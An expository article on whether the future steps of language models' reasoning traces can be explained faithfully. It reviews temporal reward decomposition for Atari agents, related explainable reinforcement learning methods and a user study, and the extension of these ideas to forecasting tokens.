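# Temporal explanations of language models' reasoning traces: whether planned future steps can be explained faithfully

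## How a language model writes a reasoning trace, and what it would mean to explain its next steps

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question by adding one small piece of text after another. Many current models first write a long stretch of working, called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought. A person reading a trace as it appears may want to know what steps will follow. A *temporal explanation* can tell them this by explaining a present choice in terms of what the agent expects or intends at later steps, and when.

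The idea comes from work on reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to play games or control machines. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) built a temporal explanation method for agents that play Atari games, described in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*. In a doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) suggested extending the method to language models. Whether this can work depends first on what a language model does between one word and the next.

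### From prefix to token

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, each a word or part of one. The *prefix* is the prompt plus everything the model has generated so far. A lookup table first turns each token in the prefix into a vector, a list of numbers, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at each position, using that position and the earlier ones. The results are the model's *hidden states*, one vector for each token position at each layer. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses the model GPT-J-6B and the prefix "Madison Square Garden is located in". GPT-J-6B has 28 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 4,096 numbers. If every word in the prefix is a single token, the six words yield 168 hidden states.

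Only one of them turns directly into output. A final step takes the last layer's hidden state at the last position and converts it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, 50,400 of them in this model. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, write the step in essentially this form:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_u z_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the hidden state, the matrix $W_u$ gives every vocabulary token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In the example, "New" is the most probable token. The program that runs the model picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the prefix and repeats the process. Once "New" is in the prefix, "York" is the most probable next token.

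Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, treat this loop as repeated calls to one function:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

$S_k$ is the text after $k$ steps, $M$ is the model, and $\oplus$ joins the new token to the end. Only the text passes from one step to the next. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person working on a problem written on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and they can add only one word to the board in each interval, so they lose anything they worked out but did not write down.

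The analogy overstates how much is lost between steps. When the model runs again on the longer prefix, it recomputes the same hidden states at the earlier positions, and the computation at the newest position uses them. (In practice, systems cache intermediate results for earlier positions to save work, but the cache holds nothing the model could not recompute from the tokens.) So something the model computed at the fortieth token can still affect the ninetieth.

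Some designs work differently. Noci and colleagues train a model to feed its hidden states back in for several steps before it emits a token, and diffusion language models repeatedly revise a sequence instead of writing from left to right. But Noci and colleagues themselves say the plain loop is still at the core of modern language models.

### Where a plan could be

Suppose someone buys 4 boxes of 12 pens and gives 9 pens away, and a model is asked how many remain. It might write "4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 9 = 39. The answer is 39." If each number and sign is one token, then after "4 × 12 =" the model might give "48" a probability of 0.97 and spread the rest over wrong products (the figures are invented). The program draws "48". This step outputs only that token, not the subtraction or the number 39, although anyone who reads the finished trace will be inclined to say that the model multiplied first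 in order to subtract afterwards.

If there was a plan to subtract, it was in the hidden states or in the text. Some of the hidden-state numbers computed over the question, or over "4 × 12 =", may already have represented a coming subtraction. A trace that opens with "First find the total, then take away 9" states its plan in the text, and every later step has those words in its prefix. The remaining possibility is that there was no plan. Once the prefix contains a question about giving pens away, followed by "48", a subtraction is the likely continuation, even if nothing in the model represented subtraction a moment earlier. The short trace above doesn't state a plan, so a reader can't tell from it whether the hidden states held one.

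A plan in the hidden states is also more limited than a plan in a person's head. The model computes its hidden states from the prefix and its weights, the numbers fixed by training, so the hidden states can't contain a decision that the prefix and weights don't determine. If they contain a plan, running the same model on the same prefix will produce the same plan.

### Reasoning traces and the reward for a final answer

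Levy and colleagues distinguish the reasoning tokens, the sequence a model emits before its final answer, from the reasoning text, which is what an English reader takes those tokens to mean. A model may produce such tokens because the prompt contains worked examples or an instruction like "let's think step by step". In recent models the behavior comes from training, much of which is reinforcement learning.

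In reinforcement learning, the *state* is the situation that the agent faces, such as the position of everything on the screen in Pac-Man. An *action* is a move that the agent can make, and the *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward* is a number that the agent receives after an action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) applies these terms to text. The state is the prefix, the action is the next token, the policy is the model's distribution over tokens, and the reward comes only at the last step. Unlike in Pac-Man, where the next state also depends on how the ghosts move, the next state here is always the old prefix plus the new token, so the only randomness is in sampling the token.

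*CPGD* (2025) also gives a coarser description, in which the state is the prompt, the whole response is a single action, and the episode ends after one step. Both descriptions are widely used for training. The coarser one has no later steps for an explanation to refer to, so a temporal explanation of a trace needs to treat tokens, or at least sentences, as separate actions.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the company DeepSeek-AI, gives the details of one such training run. For every question the model, in a first version called R1-Zero, wrote 16 outputs of up to 32,768 tokens each, a limit that the developers later doubled. Fixed rules then scored each output. It earned one reward for a correct final answer and another, of equal weight, for placing the working between designated tags. No rule judged the content of the working. The training procedure compared each output with the other 15:

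$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose all 16 outputs use the tags properly and 4 of them reach the right answer, which is worth 1. The correct outputs then score about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. Training makes outputs with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable, within limits on how far one update can move the model. Each score applies to the whole output, so it doesn't indicate which line led to the right or wrong answer.

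Over the run, the traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the model checked earlier steps and tried alternatives more often. The word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. The traces plausibly grew for the same reason that Levy and colleagues give for the usefulness of reasoning tokens in general. A single pass through the layers can do only a bounded amount of computation, and a longer trace means more passes, each able to use the results already in the text. If longer working leads to correct answers more often, a reward for correct answers favours longer working. Responses don't always grow under reinforcement learning, however. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes small models for images and text whose responses stayed short when reinforcement learning started from instruction-tuned versions. Rewarding length directly made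 the responses longer but didn't improve the models' reasoning.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek-AI trained the final R1 model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style and added a reward for the share of words in the target language. Levy and colleagues stress that training on final answers alone leaves the trace free of any constraint except usefulness. That is a good description of R1-Zero but less so of R1, whose traces can read like a person thinking aloud partly because DeepSeek-AI trained it to write that way.

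A reward given only at the end connects early tokens with late results, and Towers remarks in a footnote that this kind of training encourages more temporally aware thinking. It may, but the reward equally reinforces any habit that works without foresight, such as always computing a total first.

### Three questions about a step

Someone who asks why the model wrote "4 × 12 =" may be asking any of three things.

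- **What caused it?** The answer lies in the past and present: the question about pens, the weights, the hidden states that the model computed from them, and the luck of the draw.
- **What will it lead to?** Probably to "48", then to a subtraction, then to 39.
- **What does the model intend by it?** This asks whether the model was already representing the subtraction, and whether that representation helped to bring about the multiplication.

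Temporal explanation concerns both what a step will lead to and what the model intends by it. Everyday explanations tend to combine the two. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) quotes a participant who explained that a game-playing agent "will want to have barracks so that it can then train soldiers". Barracks do make soldiers possible in the game, but the claim that the agent wants them for this purpose could still be false. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) similarly distinguishes explaining an agent's immediate reaction, which gives no sign of intention, from explaining its behaviour by its current goal. Ruggeri (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, explains actions by their expected future outcomes, which shows a user what an action leads to but need not show what the agent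 intends by it.

A workable, testable definition of "intends" is that the model represents a later output and this representation affects what it writes beforehand. When the representation is in the hidden states, this is usually called *latent planning*. Intention in this sense is a kind of cause, since a representation of a later subtraction can affect the multiplication before it, even though the model hasn't written the subtraction yet. Someone could predict every remaining line of the trace correctly without explaining why the model wrote the current one. A claim about intention therefore needs a separate test of whether it is *faithful*, meaning true of the process that produced the text.

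### One prefix, many futures

*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) lists two ways to pick a token from the distribution. The program can take the most probable token every time, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that a token with a probability of 0.2 comes up about one time in five. Random drawing gives a single prefix many possible *continuations*. Three plausible tokens at each of 20 steps give about 3.5 billion continuations. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws less probable tokens. DeepSeek-AI trained at a temperature of 1 and lowered it to 0.7 for a later stage, where higher values had led to incoherent text.

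Most of these continuations will differ only in wording, but some will differ in substance. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the British head of state and begins with the current year. If it draws "2024", the answer is likely to be King Charles, and if it draws "2021", Queen Elizabeth. To use invented figures again, "2024" might have a probability of 0.7 and "2021" a probability of 0.3, with Charles following in 95% of continuations after "2024" and 10% after "2021". The chance of Charles is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10, or about 70%, before the draw, and either 95% or 10% after it. *Forking Fast* (2026) uses the same construction, a distribution over final answers for each point in a text.

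Before the year appears, the accurate account of what the prefix leads to is therefore the 70% figure. "It is going to say King Charles" would be wrong nearly a third of the time. When the model does end up with Queen Elizabeth, no plan formed before the draw can have settled on her, because the outcome depended on the draw. At most, the hidden states could have contained both branches, or a leaning towards one. If the most probable token is always taken, the prefix has exactly one continuation, which anyone can discover by letting the model run. Running it doesn't show whether the model was representing any of that continuation in advance.

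Bigelow and colleagues raise the possibility that even a trivial word could decide the outcome. For example, "Billy woke up in a" might lead to a story about a summer holiday, and "Billy woke up in the" to science fiction. They suggest that such cases might mean that models settle the outcome as they write instead of planning it. But such cases would not rule out planning, because a model could have prepared both stories, with the word only selecting between them, as Bigelow and colleagues also note.

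### Why the question is hard

Long traces are coherent. They introduce quantities that they use thirty lines later, and they arrive at an answer. Neither this coherence nor the token-by-token loop that generates the traces is enough to establish whether the model planned later steps in advance.

The loop doesn't exclude foresight. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

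$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This holds for any distribution over texts, including texts written by a careful planner. A writer with a full outline could also hand over the result one word at a time. Sometimes a model must compute something about a later token to get the current one right. Noci and colleagues give the example of a 4 × 4 Sudoku in which the first blank cell could hold 1 or 3, judging only by its own row and column. A later blank can only hold 3, so the first must be 1. A model that fills in the grid from left to right has to write the first cell before the later one.

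Noci and colleagues, however, point out that next-token training gives a signal about only one step, and may leave models short-sighted. Much coherent text also needs no foresight. In the pen problem, each line follows from the lines above it. A reasoning trace can make the Sudoku work the same way, because the model can look ahead in the text, writing "the later cell must be 3, so the first is 1", before it fills in the grid. The longer the trace, the less a model may need to plan in its hidden states, and the more of its planning, if it does any, may be readable in the trace.

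Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, describe two lines of research that seem to conflict. One suggests that hidden states early in a trace already encode later reasoning and even the answer, which would mean the written steps largely repeat what the model has already computed. The other, largely theoretical, holds that a single pass through the layers is too limited to do the computation many problems require, so the model must rely on the written steps and can't have a complete route before it writes them. The two may conflict less than they seem to, because a hidden state can favour 39 as the answer to the pen problem without containing anything about multiplying first.

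## Temporal explanations of reinforcement learning agents

Many reinforcement learning agents already compute a forecast of their own future, which makes them easier to explain than language models. But the forecast is a single number for each possible action, so it leaves out most of what a person would want to know.

### What a Q-value hides

The number is the *Q-value*, the total discounted reward that an agent expects if it takes a given action and then follows its policy:

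$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \cdots\right]$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action, $\pi$ the policy, and $R_{t+n}$ the reward $n$ steps from now. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the possible random outcomes after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Saying that an agent "expects" a reward means only that its neural network outputs an estimate of this average.

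Towers and colleagues illustrate the problem with a drone that can fly up or down. The upper route leads to a treasure chest worth 4 points, and the lower route passes four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-value is 3.26 for going up and 3.52 for going down. The drone goes down, but an observer can't tell why from the Q-values alone, since both routes yield 4 points in total. The discounted rewards at each step are [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81] for the lower route and [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26] for the upper route. The chest is four steps away, so discounting reduces its 4 points to 4 × 0.95⁴, or 3.26. An observer who sees both lists can work out that the drone prefers the coins because they come sooner.

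### Splitting the Q-value by time step

*Temporal Reward Decomposition* (TRD), the method that Towers and colleagues built, makes an agent output these lists itself. It relies on the linearity of expectation: the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even if the quantities depend on one another. (They usually do. A drone that misses the second coin may well miss the third.) This allows the first reward to come out of the sum:

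$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i R_{t+i}\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_t] + \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^i R_{t+i}\right]$$

The same move works on the sum that remains. After $N$ repetitions there are $N$ separate expected rewards and a remainder:

$$q_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^i R_{t+i}] + \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty} \gamma^i R_{t+i}\right]$$

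For each action, an ordinary agent outputs only the total, while a TRD agent outputs the terms as a vector of $N+1$ elements, one for each of the next $N$ steps and a last one, the tail, for everything after that. The elements add up to the Q-value, so the agent can choose actions as before. The Q-value alone doesn't determine the elements, because infinitely many vectors add up to 3.52.

The agent has to learn these vectors from experience. In ordinary Q-learning, it takes an action, observes the reward and the next state, and moves its estimate towards a target. The target is the reward it just received plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next state. TRD applies the same idea to each element. A reward that is three steps away now will be two steps away after the next move, so the target for each element comes from the element before it in the next state's vector:

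$$y_0 = R_t$$

$$y_i = \gamma\, q_{i-1}(s_{t+1}, a') \quad \text{for } 1 \le i \le N-1$$

$$y_N = \gamma\,\big(q_{N-1}(s_{t+1}, a') + q_N(s_{t+1}, a')\big)$$

The action $a'$ is the one whose vector has the largest total in the next state. The last line merges two elements because both cover rewards at least $N$ steps from the present.

In the drone example with $N = 4$, the coins are on the drone's next four moves after it has moved down once, and the vector there is [1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0]. Multiplying the first three elements by 0.95 and shifting them one place to the right gives the middle elements, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86. The tail is 0.95 × (0.86 + 0), or 0.81, and the first element is the reward for the move down itself, which is 0. The vector for moving down from the starting point is therefore [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81].

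Training reduces the squared difference between each element of the vector and the matching element of its target. Towers and colleagues also tried comparing only the totals, but the network then failed to learn the right vectors. This is expected, since a network can get the total right while putting the rewards at the wrong times.

The vector gets longer as the horizon grows, but each element can cover a group of $w$ steps instead of one to keep it short. With $N = 2$ and $w = 2$, the drone's lower route becomes [0.95, 1.76, 0.81] and its upper route [0, 0, 3.26]. The first target is then the discounted sum of the next $w$ rewards, and the other targets come from the state $w$ steps later, discounted by $\gamma^w$. Grouping steps in fives reduces a 30-step forecast from 30 elements to 6, but the forecast no longer shows when a reward will arrive within each group.

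### Retraining Atari agents

Towers and colleagues started from existing Atari agents, which were standard deep Q-networks that estimate Q-values from the pixels on the screen. For each of these, they trained a new agent with the longer output. It learned first from the old agent's stored experience and then from its own play, with a penalty for departing from the old agent's choices.

Towers and colleagues retrained agents this way for Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms Pacman, with vectors for 5 to 25 steps and several group sizes. None of these settings lowered the final scores much. With 25 single steps, one set of retrained agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms Pacman, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the agents they had learned from. Training was about 10% slower than for an ordinary agent. Towers and colleagues were surprised that longer vectors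 didn't need more training, but they leave open whether this holds for much longer vectors or harder environments.

A retrained agent picks its action by adding up these vectors, so they are part of the process that produces its behaviour, which is true of few explanation methods and is a reason to consider them faithful. But the choice depends only on the totals, so the agent would act the same if the network moved an expected reward from the third step to the fourth and kept the total unchanged. The vectors also come from the retrained agent, not the original. Towers suggests using the retrained agent to explain the original as well, because their Q-values are close, but two agents can agree on a total and still place the rewards at different times.

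### Three ways to use the vector

The most direct use is to show when the agent expects a reward. Towers and colleagues plotted the next 40 expected rewards for single screens from several games. In Space Invaders, rewards appeared every 8 or 9 steps, about as often as the agent can shoot an alien, and in Breakout about every 15 steps. Each reward in these examples is 0 or 1, so an expected reward of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a reward. The Space Invaders agent had high, narrow peaks at 6 and 15 steps ahead. The third and fourth rewards were each spread over several steps, which means the agent was less sure of their timing.

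The vector can also show which parts of the screen matter for near and for distant rewards. A saliency map colours an image by how strongly each region affects a network's output. An ordinary agent outputs only the total, but a TRD agent allows a separate map for each future step. In one Breakout screen, the ball mattered most for the reward one step ahead, while the remaining bricks mattered more than the ball for the reward 40 steps ahead.

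Finally, subtracting one action's vector from another's shows how the choice between them changes the predicted rewards. In the submarine game Seaquest, Towers and colleagues compared firing with doing nothing. The predicted reward came slightly sooner with firing, and after that the two forecasts were the same. They infer that an agent that doesn't fire now will probably fire a moment later. The Q-values would have shown only that one action was a little better.

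All three interpretations make sense to people who know the games, but the method's designers made them from a few selected screens.

### Forecasting events instead of rewards

A chart of expected rewards doesn't say what will earn them. Temporal Policy Decomposition, the method that Ruggeri introduced, can forecast any outcome that a user defines. For an outcome $o$, it estimates the average value $h$ steps after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$:

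$$O_h(s,a) = \sum_{x} P_h(x \mid s,a)\, o(x)$$

Here $x$ ranges over everything that can happen in a single step, $o(x)$ is the value of the outcome when $x$ happens, and $P_h(x \mid s,a)$ is the probability that $x$ happens $h$ steps from now if the agent follows its policy after the first action. If the outcome is an event, scored 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, this average is the probability of the event at that step. If each event also has a fixed reward, the event probabilities determine the expected rewards.

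In the example, a simulated taxi has to pick up a passenger and drop them off before its fuel runs out. Each move burns one unit of fuel, and one move in ten fails because of traffic. With 10 units, the forecast shows a pickup most likely at steps 4 to 5 and a drop-off at steps 9 to 10. It also includes some chance of refuelling, because the taxi turns back to the gas station if it meets traffic early on. With 9 units, the forecast shows refuelling between steps 4 and 12, and the pickup only from step 18. A user can therefore see that the taxi's policy changes between 9 and 10 units without watching any journeys.

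Ruggeri leaves the taxi's policy unchanged and trains a separate predictor for each type of event. Each predictor learns the expected total of the outcome over the next one, two, three and more steps, and the difference between consecutive totals gives the forecast for a single step. Ruggeri uses this indirect method because recording what the taxi does would produce no data on actions it never takes. The predictors can also learn the totals from exploratory driving, so they can forecast what would have happened if the taxi had gone east instead of south.

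The taxi's world is small enough to calculate exact probabilities, so Ruggeri could check the forecasts against them. The mean squared error was below 0.001 for every event, but the largest single errors reached 0.28 for actions that the policy chose and 0.78 for actions that it didn't. Ruggeri concludes that the explanations are reliable, which seems fair for most of them, but a user who asks a single "what if" question could get a probability that is off by more than 0.75. The predictors play no part in the taxi's decisions, so it would drive the same way without them.

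### What Q-values can't reveal after training

Yau, Russell and Hadfield aimed more directly at intention with an earlier method, in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020). They asked which future states had led an agent to value an action as it does, and whether this could be worked out after training. They argue that it is impossible in general, using a small example. An agent chooses between two paths, then makes a second choice that earns 2 points for the better option and 1 for the worse, whichever path it took. Both first moves therefore have a Q-value of 2, and the starting state is worth 2 whichever path the agent will take, so nobody can tell from that value which states the agent expects to visit.

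Yau and colleagues conclude that no method applied after training can produce explanations of this kind. The example supports only the narrower claim that Q-values alone don't determine the expected future. It doesn't rule out methods that use additional information, such as the rules of the environment, new runs of the agent, or its hidden states. Ruggeri's predictors, for instance, use further experience of the environment to learn what a trained policy leads to.

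Yau and colleagues instead collect the information during training. Their agent keeps a *belief map* for each state and action, which records how often it expects to visit every other state and take each action there. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it updates the map from the same experience and by the same amount. If $H(s,a)$ is the map and $R$ lists the reward for every state and action, the two always satisfy

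$$\sum_{s',a'} H(s,a)[s',a'] \, R(s',a') = Q(s,a)$$

The proof is by induction. The equation holds at the start, when every entry in both tables is zero, and each matched update preserves it. Deep networks start from random values, so the equation fails for them, but Yau and colleagues found that the maps still gave useful approximations.

A belief map is useful mainly because it can differ from what will actually happen. One of their blackjack agents, trained on a small, fixed set of past games, stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map showed that it did so because it overestimated the chance of going bust. Simulating the agent's future games would have shown the true odds and made its caution look unreasonable. However, the map doesn't show when the agent expects to visit a state. It adds up all future visits to each state, so in a taxi task the outward and return journeys appear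 on top of each other.

### Whether people can use the explanations

In the first survey for Towers's thesis, people preferred his videos of agent behaviour to saliency maps about four times out of five. The second survey tested whether people could use an explanation to identify an agent's goal. Towers trained four agents to play Ms Pacman with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. The 100 participants each answered 16 questions. Each question showed a screen and an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and the participant had to pick that agent's goal from the four.

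The study used four types of explanation. One was a video of what the agent had done in similar past situations. Another was a TRD summary, a chart of expected rewards with a sentence about it by GPT-4o. The two baselines were a description of the agent's best next action and a saliency map. Participants also rated each type from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct answers out of 400 | Confidence | Ease of identifying the goal | Understanding |
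|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of similar past behaviour | 213 | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| TRD summary | 140 | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Best action | 115 | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 91 | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Guessing would produce about 100 correct answers in each row. Towers gives no significance test for these counts, but a rough calculation that treats every answer as independent suggests guessing would usually produce about 83 to 117. The videos and the TRD summaries therefore did better than guessing, while the other two can't be distinguished from it.

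The result for TRD depends almost entirely on one goal. Participants recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life in 51 of 101 cases. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. For the other three goals, participants were right in 89 of 299 cases. They wrongly chose the losing agent in 24 of the 299. Of the remaining 275 answers, 32% were correct, about what guessing among three options would give.

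Yet the charts should have distinguished these goals. The agent that ate dots got a reward every two or three steps, the one that hunted pills and ghosts every 20 to 30 steps, and the one that tried to survive at every step. Towers thinks that most participants lacked the technical knowledge to connect such patterns with a goal. This is plausible, but the survey offers little direct support for it. Across all four explanation types, the 39 participants with experience of AI got 33% right and the others 36%. (Experience of AI needn't include reinforcement learning, of course.)

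GPT-4o's summaries may have added errors of their own, since a summary can be easy to read and still misstate the forecast. When Towers tried three different prompts on one Space Invaders forecast, GPT-4o placed the same expected reward at the next step with one prompt, two steps ahead with another and three steps ahead with the third.

Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. The correlation between their average confidence and their accuracy was only 0.159. People who said they were very confident after reading a description of the best action were right 21% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy clearly rose with confidence only for the videos, from 31% among unconfident answers to 60% among very confident ones. Ranking the explanations by participants' ratings would also have given the wrong order, because TRD summaries came last on all three ratings, behind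 saliency maps, which had not helped participants.

Readers can therefore learn very little from an explanation that is true of an agent, and asking them whether they understood won't reliably expose the problem. The videos are easy to follow, but they show what the agent did in similar situations, which may not be what it expects now. Towers suggests pairing the videos with descriptions of the rewards the agent anticipates. His survey asked about goals, and a chart of future rewards might do better if the question were what will happen next, and when.

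### Limits, above all sparse rewards

TRD works best when rewards are frequent. If an agent gets a single reward after 200 steps and its vector covers only the next 40, all 40 elements are close to zero and the whole Q-value is in the tail, so the vector adds little to the Q-value. Towers considers extending the vector to about 100 steps but expects a practical limit, because small errors in the many near-zero elements would make the forecast hard to read. His alternative, described only in outline, is a function that learns how the Q-value is distributed over all future time.

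Ruggeri forecasts events, which avoids part of the problem because an event can be informative even if it brings no reward. But someone must choose the events in advance, and a taxi task has fewer candidates than most.

Reading an expected reward as a probability also works only when the reward is either zero or one fixed amount. If rewards can vary, an expected reward of 2 could mean a certain 2 points or a 50% chance of 4. Towers proposes learning a full probability distribution for each step, as some agents already do for their total reward. A TRD vector also doesn't separate sources of reward, so rewards from coins and a chest at the same step would appear as one number. Towers plans to extend the method by giving each source its own vector.

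Towers tested all this on video games that award points often and show them on screen. A reasoning trace is close to the worst case for TRD because its reward comes only at the end. For language models, Towers proposes forecasting future tokens instead of rewards.

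## Carrying the method over to text generation

A language model already outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In the closing paragraphs of his thesis, Towers suggests extending this output over time, as TRD does with expected rewards, so that the model would also show when a token might appear later in the text. He connects the idea with Qi and colleagues' 2024 complaint that work on safety alignment had looked only a few tokens deep. The proposal is a conjecture, and the thesis gives no definition, training procedure or experiment for it. Researchers have trained language models to output something similar, both before and since the thesis, mostly to make them faster or more accurate. We need a more precise version of the proposal to judge whether such outputs could also serve as explanations.

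### The chance of a token at each later step

Let $p(v \mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes token $v$ straight after prefix $x$, and let $m_k(v \mid x)$ be the probability that the token $k$ steps ahead is $v$. One step ahead, this is simply the model's output. To reach the second step, the model must first write some token $u$, so the forecast is an average over every possible $u$. The same reasoning extends to any distance:

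$$m_1(v \mid x) = p(v \mid x)$$

$$m_k(v \mid x) = \sum_u p(u \mid x)\, m_{k-1}(v \mid x, u)$$

This works only if the prefix contains everything the next token depends on, as it does for a language model. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) treats a model with a limited window as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current state. The state here is the whole window of text, not just the last token.

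A token can appear many times, and a reader may care most about the first. Leaving $v$ itself out of the sum removes every continuation in which it has already appeared, which gives the probability that $v$ first appears at step $k$:

$$f_1(v \mid x) = p(v \mid x)$$

$$f_k(v \mid x) = \sum_{u \neq v} p(u \mid x)\, f_{k-1}(v \mid x, u)$$

In the pen problem, the prefix "4 × 12 =" could be followed by "48. 48 − 9 = 39. The answer is 39." If each word, number and sign is one token, "39" comes at steps 7 and 12. A model that always continued this way would have $m_7 = m_{12} = 1$ for "39", but $f_7 = 1$ and $f_{12} = 0$. If it instead wrote "48 pens." in place of "48." one time in five, everything after that would come one step later in those cases, so $f_7$ would fall to 0.8 and $f_8$ would rise to 0.2. The forecast would be less sharp only because the wording varies, since the model would still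 be certain to write 39.

To see the connection with TRD, suppose that the model earns a reward of 1 whenever it writes $v$ and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The expected reward at any step is then the probability of $v$ at that step. Once the model has written $u$, the shifted targets that Towers and colleagues use become, with a discount factor of 1:

$$y_1 = 1 \text{ if } u = v, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

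$$y_k = m_{k-1}(v \mid x, u) \quad \text{for } 2 \le k \le N$$

A TRD agent always takes the action with the largest total expected reward, whereas a language model samples its next token $u$ from $p$. Averaging the targets over these samples recovers the recursion for $m_k$. If only the first appearance of $v$ counts, every target after $y_1$ is 0 when $u = v$.

As in TRD, a final element can cover everything after step $N$. If the elements track only the first appearance of $v$, they then add up to the probability that $v$ ever appears, which is the counterpart of the Q-value. In the example, this sum is the probability that the model writes 39 at all, and the separate elements show when 39 is likely to first appear.

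In *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference*, Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025) calculated the second-step forecast this way for ordinary Pythia and Llama-3 models. Even at two steps, the sum requires a separate run of the model for every candidate next token, so they kept only the most probable tokens, up to 99% of the total probability. They consider the calculation feasible only for small $k$. With three candidates at every step, a forecast for step 20 would take more than a billion runs. Training a network on the shifted targets would avoid this, as would sampling continuations and counting how often each token appears at that step.

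The output would also be very large. For GPT-J-6B, each future step would need 50,400 numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary. Making a separate forecast for each possible next token, as TRD does for each action, would raise that to about 2.5 billion. A usable version would have to track only a small set of chosen tokens or events.

### Why forecasts for each position are not a plan

Suppose a model continues a prefix with either "red car" or "blue bus", each half the time. A second model samples the colour and the vehicle independently.

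| Continuation | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| red car | 50% | 25% |
| red bus | 0% | 25% |
| blue car | 0% | 25% |
| blue bus | 50% | 25% |

In both models' forecasts, "red" and "blue" each have a probability of 0.5 at the first step, and "car" and "bus" each have a probability of 0.5 at the second. These probabilities are all correct for the first model, but a reader who multiplied them would give "red bus" a 25% chance, even though that model never writes it. *Ideas in Inference-time Scaling can Benefit Generative Pre-training Algorithms* (2025) describes the same fault in systems that draw several future tokens independently, which can produce unwanted combinations such as "high house".

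TRD has this gap too, since its vector doesn't show whether a drone that misses one coin will miss the next. This may matter little in a game, because one coin is worth as much as another. But with a reasoning trace, a person mostly wants to know how the steps fit together. If a model might solve an equation by factoring or by the quadratic formula, forecasts for each position would mix lines from both methods and could suggest a third method that doesn't work.

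Conditioning on the next token solves the problem in the small example, because "red" makes "car" certain. But the choice that separates two methods may come thirty tokens later, and forecasts conditioned only on the next token would not show which later steps belong together. A complete account would need a probability for every whole continuation. In practice, a short list such as "50% red car, 50% blue bus" is more informative than a full set of forecasts by position, though it still doesn't show what the model has planned, only what the prefix leads to.

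### Where the analogy with Q-values fails

Towers supports his proposal with an analogy that is weaker than it looks. He argues that a language model's objective is to maximise the total probability of the correct tokens in a sequence, and that this sum resembles the Q-value, with tokens in place of actions.

A TRD agent chooses its actions by adding up its forecasts. A language model picks each token from $p(v \mid x)$ without using the forecasts for later steps, so deleting them would not change the text. In this respect, the forecasts are closer to Ruggeri's separate predictors than to TRD.

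Some reinforcement learning agents estimate future reward only during training, using a critic that judges the policy. Towers and colleagues extend TRD to these estimates, so it could also split the estimates of a language model trained with a critic. But the critic doesn't write the text, and DeepSeek-AI's training procedure doesn't use one.

The pretraining sum also differs from a Q-value because it adds up one-step scores along a text that someone else wrote, whereas a Q-value averages over the agent's own possible futures. At every position in pretraining, the model receives the true preceding text, whatever it would have written itself. This is usually called *teacher forcing* (*Looking beyond the next token*). Suppose the training text is "red car". Training scores the model on the probability of "red", which is 0.5 in the example above, and then on the probability of "car" after "red",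 which is 1. A forecast made before either word would give "car" a probability of 0.5, but pretraining never scores that forecast.

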